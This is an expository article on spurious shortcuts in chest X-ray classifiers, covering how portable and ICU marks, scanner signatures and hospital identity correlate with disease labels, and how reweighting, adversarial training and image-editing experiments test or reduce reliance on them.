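# Spurious shortcuts in chest X-ray training data: acquisition marks, masked text and tests by image editing

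## How chest X-rays are taken and marked, and what a shortcut is

A chest X-ray, or chest radiograph, is a shadow picture of the heart, lungs and ribs. It is the most common medical imaging study worldwide. Since 2017, four large public collections have given researchers more than 870,000 chest X-rays with diagnostic labels for training image classifiers. These classifiers are neural networks that take an image and return the probability that the patient has each finding on a list. Many of the images contain printed text. Some of it, such as the word "PORTABLE" or the name of an intensive care unit, is a clue to how sick the patient was, and a network can predict disease from that clue without using the lungs' appearance.

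### In the X-ray room and at the bedside

For an ordinary chest X-ray, the patient stands in an X-ray room with the chest against the detector and breathes in while the beam passes from back to front. This produces the posteroanterior (PA) view. A second picture, the lateral view, shows the chest from the side. The American College of Radiology's guideline, the *ACR–SPR–STR Practice Parameter for the Performance of Chest Radiography*, treats these two upright views as routine and calls for at least 72 inches (1.8 metres) between the X-ray source and the detector. For adults who cannot stand or might fall, it allows a sitting picture with the beam running from front to back, called the anteroposterior (AP) view.

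A portable radiograph is a chest X-ray taken at the bedside with a mobile machine, almost always as an AP view. The American College of Radiology's *ACR–SPR–STR Practice Parameter for the Performance of Portable (Mobile Unit) Chest Radiography* lists the patients who should have one: those who are on life-support devices, critically ill or unstable, or too unwell to travel to the X-ray room, and those with heart or lung symptoms after chest surgery or major trauma. It also includes checks for a collapsed lung straight after a chest procedure and images taken during operations. Nearly all of these uses involve a grave condition or a recent intervention. According to the review *Patient radiation safety in the intensive care unit*, intensive care doctors request chest X-rays more than any other imaging test and fairly often order them daily, so one very ill patient can contribute many portable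 images to a dataset.

*Radiological Cardiothoracic Ratio in Evidence-Based Medicine* gives three reasons why the heart looks bigger in a bedside AP view than in a PA view. The heart sits near the front of the chest, so it lies further from the detector in an AP view; the X-ray source is closer to the patient; and a sick patient often cannot take or hold a full breath. The first two increase magnification, which equals the distance from source to detector divided by the distance from source to heart. Suppose the middle of the heart lies 4 inches from the detector in a PA view and 6 inches from it in an AP view. With the source 72 inches from the detector, the PA view enlarges the heart by a factor of 72/68, or 6%. At 40 inches, which *Reading chest radiographs in the critically ill (Part I)* describes as more usual in intensive care, the AP view enlarges it by a factor of 40/34, or 18%.

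Posture also changes the image. When a patient lies flat, more blood goes to the top of the lungs, and fluid around the lung, which settles with a curved upper edge in a standing patient, spreads into a diffuse haze. Bustos, Salinas and colleagues (2019) add in *PadChest* that in a PA view the shoulder blades fall outside the lungs and air shows in the stomach. They also point out that a radiologist's first task is to identify the view, since a heart that would count as enlarged on a PA image may be normal on an AP one. A classifier therefore should not always ignore how the picture was taken. The view becomes a shortcut when the classifier relies on it, or on a word that indicates it, instead of interpreting the rest of the image.

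### What ends up in the pixels

Under the American College of Radiology's guideline for standard examinations, every image should carry a permanent mark giving the facility, the patient's name and identification number, the right or left side, the patient's position, and the date and time. The side mark, or laterality marker, is usually a letter near a shoulder. Many machines write such information into the image as a burned-in annotation, which replaces the original pixel values. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs with free-text reports*, note that the machine adds the annotation before it sends the image to the hospital archive, so nobody can recover a version without the text.

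Hospital image files also have a header, a list of text fields stored beside the pixels in a format called DICOM. Researchers could use the header to balance the data by view, but it is often incomplete. Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025), in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, checked one commonly used field, the series description, in 22,274 images. It gave the view in only 56.5% of them, and in 2.9% of those, relying on it would have mislabelled a side view as a frontal one.

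Before a hospital can publish its images, it has to remove whatever identifies the patient. For MIMIC-CXR, Johnson and colleagues converted each image to pure black and white at three thresholds, ran character-recognition software on the results, and compared the recovered text with patterns typical of identifying details. Where text looked like a patient identifier or a date, they set every pixel in a rectangle around it to black. They deliberately kept text useful to radiologists, such as the orientation of the image. Two people then checked each of 6,900 images by eye. They set aside 180 for a second look, and none of these turned out to identify anyone. The most common reasons for a second look included the name of a hospital location, such as "MICU" (medical intensive care unit), and obscure technical notes, such as "prt rr slot 11".

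The procedure therefore protected privacy but left in place some of the text that tracks severity. US privacy law is concerned with who the patient is, and a ward name shared by thousands of patients identifies nobody, so leaving it in was not an oversight. *VinDr-CXR* (2020), another open collection, was stricter and used an algorithm to remove all text from the images, followed by a manual check that none remained. Covering text with a rectangle, called a mask, can fail to remove the text's signal, partly because a black mask is easy to see.

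### Four public datasets

Research on chest X-ray classifiers relies heavily on four datasets, which together have been cited more than 10,000 times (Dack and Dai, 2025, *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*).

ChestX-ray14 comes from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). *ChestX-ray8* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first version, which had frontal images from 1992 to 2015 and labels for eight diseases. The extended version has 14 labels and 112,120 images from 30,805 patients.

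Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) built *CheXpert* from 224,316 images of 65,240 inpatients and outpatients at Stanford Hospital, taken from October 2002 to July 2017, and labelled the images for 14 observations. In *CheXpert Plus*, Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues (2024) added the radiologists' reports, patient demographics and up to 47 header fields, including the view and a flag for burned-in text. They guarantee that the pixels match those of the 2019 release, so any mark that survived the first clean-up is still there.

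MIMIC-CXR holds 377,110 images from 227,835 examinations of 65,379 patients, all of whom visited the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2011 and 2016. Each examination comes with its written report.

PadChest has 160,868 images of about 67,000 patients from the San Juan hospital in Alicante, Spain, from 2009 to 2017. Its labels are much more detailed, covering 174 findings and 19 diagnoses. Bustos and colleagues had physicians label 27% of the reports by hand and trained a neural network to label the rest.

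The collections differ in how ill their patients were. Portable AP examinations account for 33.5% of the images in MIMIC-CXR. The share of AP views is higher when counted by examination, partly because an upright visit usually produces two images and a bedside visit one. *LaB-RAG* (2024), a paper on generating radiology reports, uses one image per examination and reports about 55% AP for MIMIC-CXR and 85% for CheXpert Plus, among examinations whose report has a summary section. Tubes, pacemakers and other support devices are also more common in CheXpert. Irvin and colleagues found them in the reports of 56% of CheXpert training examinations, while Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, found them in 29% for MIMIC-CXR. Two hospitals are too few to prove much, but we would expect this pattern if bedside imaging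 is more common among severely ill patients.

### From a written report to a training signal

Labeling hundreds of thousands of images by hand would take too long, so the makers of these datasets drew most labels from radiologists' existing reports. The CheXpert tool first searches each report's summary for phrases that name a finding. It then classifies each mention as positive, negative or uncertain, so "no evidence of pulmonary edema" counts as a negative mention of edema (fluid in the lungs). Finally, it merges the mentions into one label per finding, which is positive if any mention is positive.

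Training then adjusts the network until its probabilities fit those labels. In the simplest version that Irvin and colleagues tried, the quantity to minimise, called the loss, is for each image

L(X, y) = −Σ [ y · log p(X) + (1 − y) · log(1 − p(X)) ]

where X is the image, y is 1 if the label for a finding is positive and 0 if it is negative, and p(X) is the network's probability for that finding. The sum runs over the 14 findings and skips the uncertain ones. A network that gives 0.9 to a finding the report confirms pays 0.11; one that gives it 0.1 pays 2.30.

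This formula uses only the whole image and the label, with no term for where in the picture the evidence should come from. The loss for a predicted probability of 0.9 is the same whether the prediction rests on a white patch in the lung or on six letters in the corner. Little location data exists, even in ChestX-ray8, where a radiologist drew boxes around the disease in 983 of 108,948 images, mainly so that others could test how well a network locates it. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) write in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* that as long as corner text correlates with the label, no correction pushes the network away from it, and further training on the same hospital's images may strengthen the network's reliance on the text.

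The labels make the problem worse because they come from reports, and the radiologist who wrote each report had access to a short account of the patient's condition, the reason for the examination and earlier images. Some labels inherently depend on such knowledge. Bustos and colleagues argue that pneumonia, for instance, is diagnosed largely from symptoms, laboratory tests and clinical judgement. Chambon and colleagues compared automatic labels with radiologists' readings using the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. One set of labels scored 0.93 against radiologists who read only the reports and 0.34 against radiologists who looked only at the images. The image comparison covered only 154 cases, and the best alternative set of labels scored 0.44. If part of a label reflects something the doctor knew but the lungs do not show, a printed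 clue about the patient's ward can predict that part better than the lungs can.

### How severity links the mark to the disease

Severe illness makes the chest more likely to show disease. It also keeps the patient in bed, so staff bring a mobile X-ray machine, and the image is marked "PORTABLE". Because the diseased lung and the printed word share a cause, each predicts the other within one hospital. The word has no effect on the lung, so erasing it from the image would not change the patient's illness.

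A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not evidence of the disease, and it may stop predicting the label in other data. Selby and colleagues give text annotations and patient positioning as examples in chest X-rays.

The mark does carry information about disease. A doctor who hears that a patient is in intensive care rightly expects to find more of it. But that expectation holds only for hospitals with similar habits about whom they image in bed, and the classifier cannot detect when those habits change. The doctor at the bedside also already knows that the patient is in bed, so a probability based only on that fact adds nothing.

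### An example with 1,000 images

A hypothetical hospital has 1,000 chest X-rays, 400 portable and 600 upright. A disease appears in half of the portable images but only a tenth of the upright ones.

| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portable | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Upright | 60 | 540 | 600 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

A hypothetical model labels an X-ray diseased if it contains the word "PORTABLE" and healthy otherwise. It would correctly label 200 of the 260 diseased cases, a sensitivity of 77%, and 540 of the 740 healthy ones, a specificity of 73%.

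The usual measure of such a model's performance is the AUC, the chance that it scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table gives 260 × 740 = 192,400 pairs of one diseased and one healthy image. In 108,000 of them (200 × 540), the diseased image is portable and the healthy one upright, so the model ranks them correctly. In 12,000 (60 × 200), the reverse is true and the model ranks them wrongly. In the remaining 72,400, both images are of the same type and tie. The AUC is therefore (108,000 + 36,200) / 192,400, or 0.75. A developer who saw that figure might well conclude that the model had learned something about lungs, although it uses only the type of image.

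Training leads to this shortcut because it lowers the loss. With the same numbers, a network that uses only the overall rate does best by predicting 26% for every image, at an average loss of 0.573. Predicting 50% for portable images and 10% for upright ones lowers the loss to 0.472, a fall of almost a fifth. This takes only one printed word, which a network may well learn to detect more easily than the faint and varied signs of disease.

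At a hospital where every image is marked "portable", the model gives every patient the same score, so every pair of patients ties and the AUC is 0.5. At the old cut-off, it classifies everyone as diseased. The AUC is also 0.5 at a hospital whose machines don't print the word, but there the model classifies everyone as healthy.

A fresh sample from the first hospital would not reveal this, because the 400 and the 600 would recur in the same proportions. An external test, on images from a hospital that supplied no training data, could reveal it, but only if the second hospital's habits differ. An easier check, which needs no outside images, is to compute the AUC among the portable images alone, where the imaginary model's AUC drops to 0.5. Real data can be more lopsided than this example. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and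 colleagues, 2018) reports an AUC of 0.861 for pneumonia from sorting images only by which of two hospital systems they came from.

A shortcut can be an object in the image as well as text. Doctors treat a pneumothorax, air that has escaped around the lung, by inserting a chest drain, and the tube shows up on the next X-ray. Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, trained pneumothorax classifiers on up to 24,000 CheXpert images and tested them on pneumothorax cases with and without drains. Both tests used the same 300 images with neither pneumothorax nor drain for comparison. With the largest training set, the AUC was 0.85 when all the pneumothorax cases had drains and 0.77 when none did. On NIH images the figures were 0.81 and 0.66. A classifier that works best on patients who have already been treated is of limited use. The gap suggests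 that the classifiers rely on the tube but does not prove it, because patients with drains may differ in other ways that make the diagnosis easier.

### Decodable and used

With every kind of shortcut, a feature may be decodable without the classifier using it. A feature is decodable if some model could predict it from the image, and a classifier uses it if changing the feature changes the classifier's output. It is far easier to show that a feature is decodable than that a classifier uses it.

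Dack and Dai tested whether the source of a chest X-ray can be decoded from the image. They took 100,000 images from each of the four datasets, cropped them to the lungs, put black patches over the two top corners, where most artefacts sit, and trained networks to identify which dataset each image came from. Their best network scored 99%, compared with 25% for guessing, and it still scored 89% when its only input was a line drawing of the organs' outlines. Information about the source is evidently spread throughout the image. But these networks were trained to find the source, so the results don't show whether a pneumonia classifier trained on the same images would rely on it.

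To establish that a network uses a mark, an experimenter has to change either the image or the network. Muhumuza and Kalenzi did both with a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and weights them using many small components called attention heads. One head concentrated on the top-left corner instead of the lungs in 123 of 200 chest X-rays, and its attention shifted when they replaced the corner text with plausible surrounding texture. They then switched that head off in a disease classifier of the same design. The predicted label changed in 4.9% of the images where the head had concentrated on the corner and in 5.2% of the others, a negligible difference. Muhumuza and Kalenzi believe that other parts of the network carry the same information, but the classifier's answers may also never have depended much on the text.

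## Hospital data: how portable and ICU marks track disease

Unedited hospital data can show how closely an acquisition mark tracks disease and how easily a network detects the mark. Zech and colleagues examined both in a 2018 study, which they believed was the first to test whether X-ray networks work at hospitals that supplied no training data.

### Three hospital systems

The study used 158,323 frontal chest X-rays: 112,120 from the NIH Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from Indiana University's network. The pneumonia label was positive for 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. Most Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients, whereas all the Indiana images came from outpatients. The labelling software also applied a looser standard to Mount Sinai's reports, counting pneumonia as present when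 the radiologist only raised it as a possibility, so part of the gap reflects wording rather than illness.

Zech and colleagues trained the same kind of network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both, then tested each version on patients it had not seen. The AUCs were:

| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
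| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Within each hospital, the network trained on both did about as well as the network trained there alone, so the gain in pooled AUC, to 0.931, comes from comparisons between hospitals. At these pneumonia rates, about 73% of the pairs that make up the pooled AUC match a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia against an NIH patient without it. A network can rank all of those pairs correctly by recognising the hospital, which is why sorting by hospital alone gives 0.861.

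A shortcut may not explain all of the difference between pooled and separate AUCs. The network trained only at Mount Sinai scored 0.862 on the pooled images, even though it could not have learned that pneumonia was rarer at NIH. Mount Sinai's patients may have had more visible disease.

To isolate the effect of the pneumonia rates, Zech and colleagues drew five samples of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% in every sample but varied how the cases were split between the hospitals.

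| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on both, pooled | AUC on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on new patients from the same two hospitals. This is good evidence that the networks used the hospital's identity, and not just that the identity is decodable. The decline at Indiana is less certain, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the confidence intervals are wide (0.552 to 0.730 for the lowest figure, 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced sample).

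The experiment doesn't show which image feature revealed the hospital. A separate network, trained to identify the hospital, was correct for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. The metal tokens that technicians use to mark left or right were especially strong clues. But when Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty, so removing the token would have left many other clues.

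### Departments and scanners within one hospital

Training and using a network at a single hospital does not necessarily avoid the problem. Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell whether Mount Sinai's portable images came from the inpatient wards or the emergency department. It correctly classified all 5,805 ward images and all 449 emergency images in the test set. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%).

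The researchers found the explanation only afterwards, by looking through the images. The wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm. The hospital archive stored the Fujifilm images with inverted colours, so that air looked white. These images also carried distinctive text giving the side of the body and the use of a portable scanner, but covering that text would not have removed the colour inversion.

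The department was a poor shortcut to pneumonia, even though the images could be separated perfectly by department. The wards supplied about 94% of the portable images with pneumonia and about 92% of those without it, so sorting by department alone gives an AUC of only about 0.51. Zech and colleagues warn that the gap could be much larger at a hospital that used one maker's machines in intensive care and another's for outpatients.

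A more recent example comes from PadChest, whose images all come from one Spanish hospital. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, compared images from the dataset's two scanner makers. Their training set had 219 cases of pneumothorax among 34,439 Philips images but only 29 among 34,683 Imaging Dynamics images, about one-eighth the rate. In the test set, sorting by maker alone would give an AUC of about 0.73. An enlarged heart was about equally common for both makers, appearing in 9.3% of the Philips training images and 8.7% of the others. The usefulness of a scanner signature as a shortcut can therefore depend heavily on the disease.

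Pedersen and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the output of MedCLIP, an existing network trained on chest X-rays and reports. For pneumothorax, the AUC was 0.875 over all PadChest test images, 0.801 on those from Philips scanners and 0.852 on those from Imaging Dynamics scanners. We would expect the pooled AUC to be higher than both separate ones if the classifier used the scanner's maker, but the Imaging Dynamics figure is based on four cases. The Imaging Dynamics images also have an "R" marker in the corner, and the researchers could not tell whether any shortcut came from that letter or from the scanner's characteristic noise.

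### Naming the dataset

In 2025, Dack and Dai trained a network to name each image's source dataset. It scored 99% even though they had tried to hide the source by cropping the images, covering the top corners, saving them all with the same compression, resizing them to the same dimensions and standardising each image's brightness. No patient appeared in both the training and test sets.

Dack and Dai then tried to make the task harder, with limited success. Keeping only the heart, the lungs and the vessels next to them left the score at 99%. Cutting the cropped images into patches and shuffling them left it at 98%, and shrinking them to 32 by 32 pixels, too small for printed words to be legible, left it at 94%. Combining blurring, brightness changes and image blending left it at 96%. Only shuffling the individual pixels lowered the score sharply, to 63%, which is still far above chance. They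 conclude that brightness and texture carry most of the signal.

Their images included both AP and PA views, so the network could have relied partly on each dataset's share of bedside patients. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, ruled this out by using only PA views from the same four datasets. Their network still identified the source dataset with an overall F1 score of 0.993, although it missed about a tenth of the CheXpert images. They left the printed text in place, but Dack and Dai's heart-and-lung images show that a network can recognise the source without it.

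Differences between datasets, including these signatures, cannot fully explain why disease classifiers fail on images from elsewhere. Rafferty and Rajan trained seven types of network to recognise five diseases and normal images, and most did much worse on other datasets. One network trained on PadChest had an average AUC of 0.944 on PadChest, 0.814 on ChestX-ray14 and 0.578 on MIMIC-CXR. But the results were erratic. Two networks trained on the same MIMIC-CXR images, and so with access to the same signatures, scored 0.860 and 0.485 on PadChest.

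A network's ability to name an X-ray's source also shows only that a shortcut is available. A network trained to detect pneumonia benefits only from traces of the source that help predict pneumonia, and it may not use even those.

### When the link reverses

Portable images do not always indicate a higher chance of disease. Janizek, Erion and DeGrave (2020), in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, found that the pneumonia label in CheXpert was positive for 2.1% of AP images and 3.9% of PA images, the opposite of the usual pattern. One possible reason is that many bedside images are taken to check tubes or to follow up surgery. A network that learned from CheXpert to treat the AP view as a sign that pneumonia is less likely would make errors at a hospital where pneumonia is more common in AP images.

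During the COVID-19 pandemic, a portable mark became a possible sign of infection. *Enhance Portable Radiograph for Fast and High Accurate COVID-19 Monitoring* notes that American College of Radiology guidance made portable X-rays the preferred type for suspected COVID-19, to limit the spread of infection. *An overview of the National COVID-19 Chest Imaging Database* reports that, for similar reasons, portable images were expected to be more common among infected patients in the UK's national collection, and this was examined as a possible source of bias. *On the Composition and Limitations of Publicly Available COVID-19 X-Ray Imaging Datasets* (2020) found significantly more COVID-19 among the AP images in one public collection.

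Yet *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs* reports the reverse for a test set of 5,893 images, in which 11.3% of the portable images and 15.0% of those from fixed machines came from patients with COVID-19. The classifier had an AUC of 0.68 on portable images, 0.69 on fixed-machine images and 0.67 overall. The AUC was no higher when the two groups were pooled, so there is no sign that the classifier benefited from recognising the type of machine.

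A classifier's errors can also suggest whether it relies on the view. *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022) describes a method for finding what a network's errors have in common. In one dataset, just over a third of the images were AP, often with "AP" or "portable" printed on them. These images tended to be hard for the network to classify when the patient was healthy and easy when the patient was ill. A network that treats the AP view as a sign of disease would make such errors, although the pattern was reversed for at least one finding. In *Hierarchical Analysis of Visual COVID-19 Features from Chest Radiographs* (2021), the view was more strongly associated with a network's errors than any other attribute examined, and AP images had the higher error rate. But AP images are also less clear and more varied, so they would probably cause more errors even without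 a shortcut.

### Useful context or a shortcut?

Radiologists read an image alongside the patient's history, and Zech and colleagues list their networks' lack of that history as a limitation. If knowing that a patient is in intensive care improves a doctor's judgement, it is not obvious why a network should ignore that information.

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) measured how much such context improves fracture prediction from hip X-rays. The image alone gave an AUC of 0.78. Adding facts about the patient, such as age and a recent fall, raised it to 0.86, and adding facts about the hospital process, such as the scanner and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority, raised it to 0.91. The hospital facts alone gave 0.89, higher than the image alone.

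The same study also gives a strong reason not to let a network pick up context from the pixels. When Badgeley and colleagues matched test patients with and without fractures on personal characteristics, the image network's AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner, department and other hospital facts, it fell to 0.52, about the same as chance. Nearly all of the network's apparent skill had come from information the hospital already had. Another team's hip fracture network kept an AUC of 0.99 in a similar test, so this dependence is not inevitable, though that test matched patients on fewer facts.

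A doctor who doesn't know that the network has used the context may count it twice. In the earlier example of 1,000 images, the disease was present in 26% of all patients and 50% of those with portable images. Suppose a network detects the word "PORTABLE", uses no information from the lungs and outputs 50%. The doctor knows that the patient is in bed and so already puts the chance of disease at 50%. If the doctor takes the rise from 26% to 50% as new evidence from the lungs, they will multiply the odds of disease by 2.85 and reach an estimate of 74%, when the correct estimate is still 50%.

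Badgeley and colleagues simulated this mistake by combining the image network's output with patient facts as if the two were independent. The combination had an AUC of 0.84, slightly below the 0.86 of a model that took the overlap into account and above the 0.79 of the patient facts alone. However, the AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients, so it can stay high while the probabilities are badly inflated, as in the example.

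Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025) applied the matching idea to chest X-rays in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, using MIMIC-CXR patients who had been in hospital before. They predicted the labels of later X-rays from the discharge summaries of earlier stays alone, with an AUC of 0.75 for edema, 0.71 for pneumothorax and 0.59 for pneumonia. They then paired each positive image with a negative one from a patient with a similar predicted risk. On these pairs, an image classifier's AUC fell from 0.879 to 0.722 for pneumothorax and from 0.92 to 0.85 for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung).

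Wang and colleagues acknowledge two possible explanations for this fall. The classifier may have been inferring the patient's history from irrelevant features of the image. Or high-risk patients without the disease may have lungs that look more like diseased ones, which would make their images harder for any reader to classify. A second test kept all the images but weighted them so that the notes no longer predicted the label. The falls were smaller in this test, and statistically significant for only six of the 13 labels. The classifier's performance is therefore unlikely to have come mainly from inferring the history.

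The mark's usefulness as context therefore depends partly on who receives the prediction. Software that sorts a queue of unread images without access to patients' records might do better if it uses the type of image, provided that it stays at one hospital whose practices don't change. A doctor at the bedside needs to know what the lungs show beyond what the type of image already suggests. In both cases, entering the type of image as a separate input seems safer than letting the network infer it from the pixels, because staff can then see it and adjust for it.

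Testing a network on X-rays from other hospitals may not reveal that it relies on a shortcut. Zech and colleagues point out that a network relying on common medical practice, such as using portable scanners for the sickest patients, could work well at many hospitals and still be of little clinical use.

### Training a network to ignore the mark

One remedy is to weight the training images so that the mark is no longer linked to the disease. Each image gets the weight P(y) / P(y | v), where P(y) is how common its label y is overall and P(y | v) is how common that label is among images of the same type v. In the example, a diseased portable image gets 0.26 / 0.50 = 0.52 and a diseased upright one gets 0.26 / 0.10 = 2.6. After weighting, the disease rate is 26% in both groups, and the word "PORTABLE" no longer predicts the disease. The drawback is that the 60 diseased upright images now count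 for more than the 200 diseased portable ones, so the network depends heavily on a few cases. Deleting images until the rates match is simpler but discards data. Janizek and colleagues tried this on CheXpert and had to remove 77,117 AP images, or 35% of the training data.

Their preferred method trains a second network, called an adversary, to guess the view from the first network's pneumonia score. The two networks take turns to train, and the first one minimises

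−log p(y | x) + log p(v | s)

where x is the image, s is its pneumonia score and v is its view. The first term is the usual penalty for a wrong diagnosis. The second is lower when the adversary gives the true view a low probability, so the classifier does best by producing scores that reveal nothing about the view. Janizek and colleagues trained on CheXpert and tested on MIMIC-CXR, where this classifier outperformed both a standard one and versions that used the simpler remedies. This suggests that the standard classifier's scores did depend on the view, though it doesn't show whether the printed word or the patient's posture was responsible.

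Ignoring the mark can also reduce accuracy. If pneumonia is more common in one view, even a perfect classifier would give that view higher scores on average, and the adversary would penalise it. *Causally motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (2021) tested several remedies on CheXpert after removing many of the women without pneumonia from the training data, so that a patient's sex became a shortcut. Combining example weights with a penalty for representing men and women differently inside the network gave the best results on test data where sex no longer predicted pneumonia. Two methods that applied such a penalty without suitable weights were less accurate.

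Removing a shortcut at one hospital may not help at another. In *On Mitigating Shortcut Learning for Fair Chest X-Ray Classification Under Distribution Shift* (2023), Yang, Zhang and colleagues applied five existing methods to classifiers that could use patients' demographic traits as shortcuts. The methods narrowed the performance gaps between groups on the original dataset, but the improvement often disappeared at five other hospitals. Some other performance measures got worse, which led Yang and colleagues to question whether removing such shortcuts is worthwhile.

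## Experiments that swap, add or plant marks

The most direct way to test whether a network uses a mark is to change only that mark in the image and compare the network's output before and after.

Almost any edit changes the output a little, because it replaces some pixels and may create new edges. The experiment therefore needs a control, such as an edit of the same size elsewhere in the image. The mark matters if editing it changes the output more than the control edits do. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) applies this reasoning to models that answer written questions about X-rays. One test compares how many answers change when a marked region is covered with how many change when a region of equal size elsewhere is covered. Another replaces the whole image with one from a different patient with either the same label or the opposite one.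 If the answers change equally often in both cases, the model is reacting to the new image and not to the disease.

Before training, experimenters can also plant a mark on the images of diseased patients, or choose patients so that some trait correlates with the disease. They can then test the trained network on images where the correlation no longer holds.

### Swapping side markers in COVID-19 images

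Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected the disease accurately in chest X-rays. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) investigated how such networks made their predictions. The teams had typically taken all their positive images from one source and all their negatives from another, so any consistent difference between the sources, such as the style of the side marker, predicted the label perfectly.

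DeGrave and colleagues built two datasets. They assembled the first in the usual way, with 408 positive images from GitHub-COVID, a collection taken from scientific papers and websites, and 112,120 negative images from ChestX-ray14. The second was meant to be fairer. Its 1,596 positive images, from a group of hospitals, and its 96,270 negative images, from PadChest, came from the same region of Spain. The researchers left out AP images of patients lying down, which would have been an obvious clue to severe illness.

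The networks did very well on new images from the sources they had trained on. But the network trained on the first dataset lost half of its predictive performance when tested on the second. If performance means the AUC's distance above 0.5, that loss would lower a perfect AUC to 0.75. The network trained on the Spanish images also did badly on the other dataset, so taking both kinds of image from one region had not solved the problem.

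The researchers tested two other explanations for the drop and found support for neither. Simpler networks, which might have been less prone to learning quirks of the data, did no better. The researchers also changed the definition of a positive case, because images in scientific papers probably show clearer signs of COVID-19 than those of patients who merely tested positive. The drop remained even when they counted as positive only the Spanish images in which a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

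To find out what the networks might be using, DeGrave and colleagues first made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted the side markers, the image edges or the diaphragm.

They also trained a CycleGAN, a system that learns to translate images from one group into another. One of its networks, G, edits a negative image x to look positive, and another, F, edits a positive image y to look negative. Two more networks try to distinguish edited images from real ones, and G and F train to fool them. A further term in the loss,

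‖F(G(x)) − x‖ + ‖G(F(y)) − y‖,

is the total pixel difference after an image has been translated and then translated back. It keeps the edited image close to the original. The CycleGAN made the lungs whiter or darker, as real disease would, but it also frequently added or removed side markers and changed the brightness of the image borders. The COVID-19 classifiers reliably assigned the edited images to their new class, so the edits must have included most of what the classifiers used. Since G and F changed the lungs and the markers together, however, this test could not separate their effects.

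The researchers therefore swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative image by hand and measured the change in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the network's probability of COVID-19. The swap lowered the positive image's log odds by 5.63 and raised the negative image's by 13.85. A drop of 5.63 would take a probability of 99% down to 26%, and a rise of 13.85 would take 0.1% up to 99.9%.

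As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. They computed the p-value as (r + 1) / (1,000 + 1), where r is the number of random patches that changed the output more than the marker did. It was 0.001 for the positive image, where no random patch did so, and 0.005 for the negative image, where four did. The control is necessary because an arbitrary patch can occasionally change such a network's output by a large amount, as those four did.

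A similar test examined posture, a shortcut that would remain even if every printed letter were covered. The shoulders tended to sit at the top edge of positive images and slightly lower in negative ones. When the researchers moved the shoulders and collarbones of a negative image to its top corners, the log odds of COVID-19 rose by 6.57, again a larger increase than all but four of 1,000 random patches produced.

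These figures come from individual images, so they show that a marker can reverse a diagnosis but not how often it does. The control is also imperfect, because a random patch rarely contains a sharp white letter. But both images had a marker before and after the swap, and both scores moved in the expected direction, so the marker's style probably mattered, not just its presence.

DeGrave and colleagues also warn that the networks' remaining performance on the other dataset may come partly from shortcuts. Networks can recognise the view and the patient's sex at new hospitals, and the difference in shoulder position appeared in both datasets. They conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of COVID-19. That may be an underestimate, because differences in image processing could also make real disease harder for a network to recognise at a new hospital.

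### Planting symbols on the training images

An experimenter who plants a mark knows exactly how strongly it predicts the disease. Palepu and Beam (2022), in *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, assigned a symbol to each of five findings and added the symbols to MIMIC-CXR images. They left each image unmarked with a probability of 10%. Each remaining image got the symbols for all the findings it had, with a probability of 90%, or for all the findings it did not have, with a probability of 10%. Each symbol therefore appeared on 81% of the images with its finding and 9% of those without it.

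If a mark appears on a fraction a of the diseased images and a fraction b of the others, ranking images by the mark alone gives an AUC of (1 + a − b) / 2, which is 0.86 for these symbols. A network trained on unmarked images had an average AUC of 0.866 on unmarked test images, so a symbol was about as informative as everything the network could detect in the chest.

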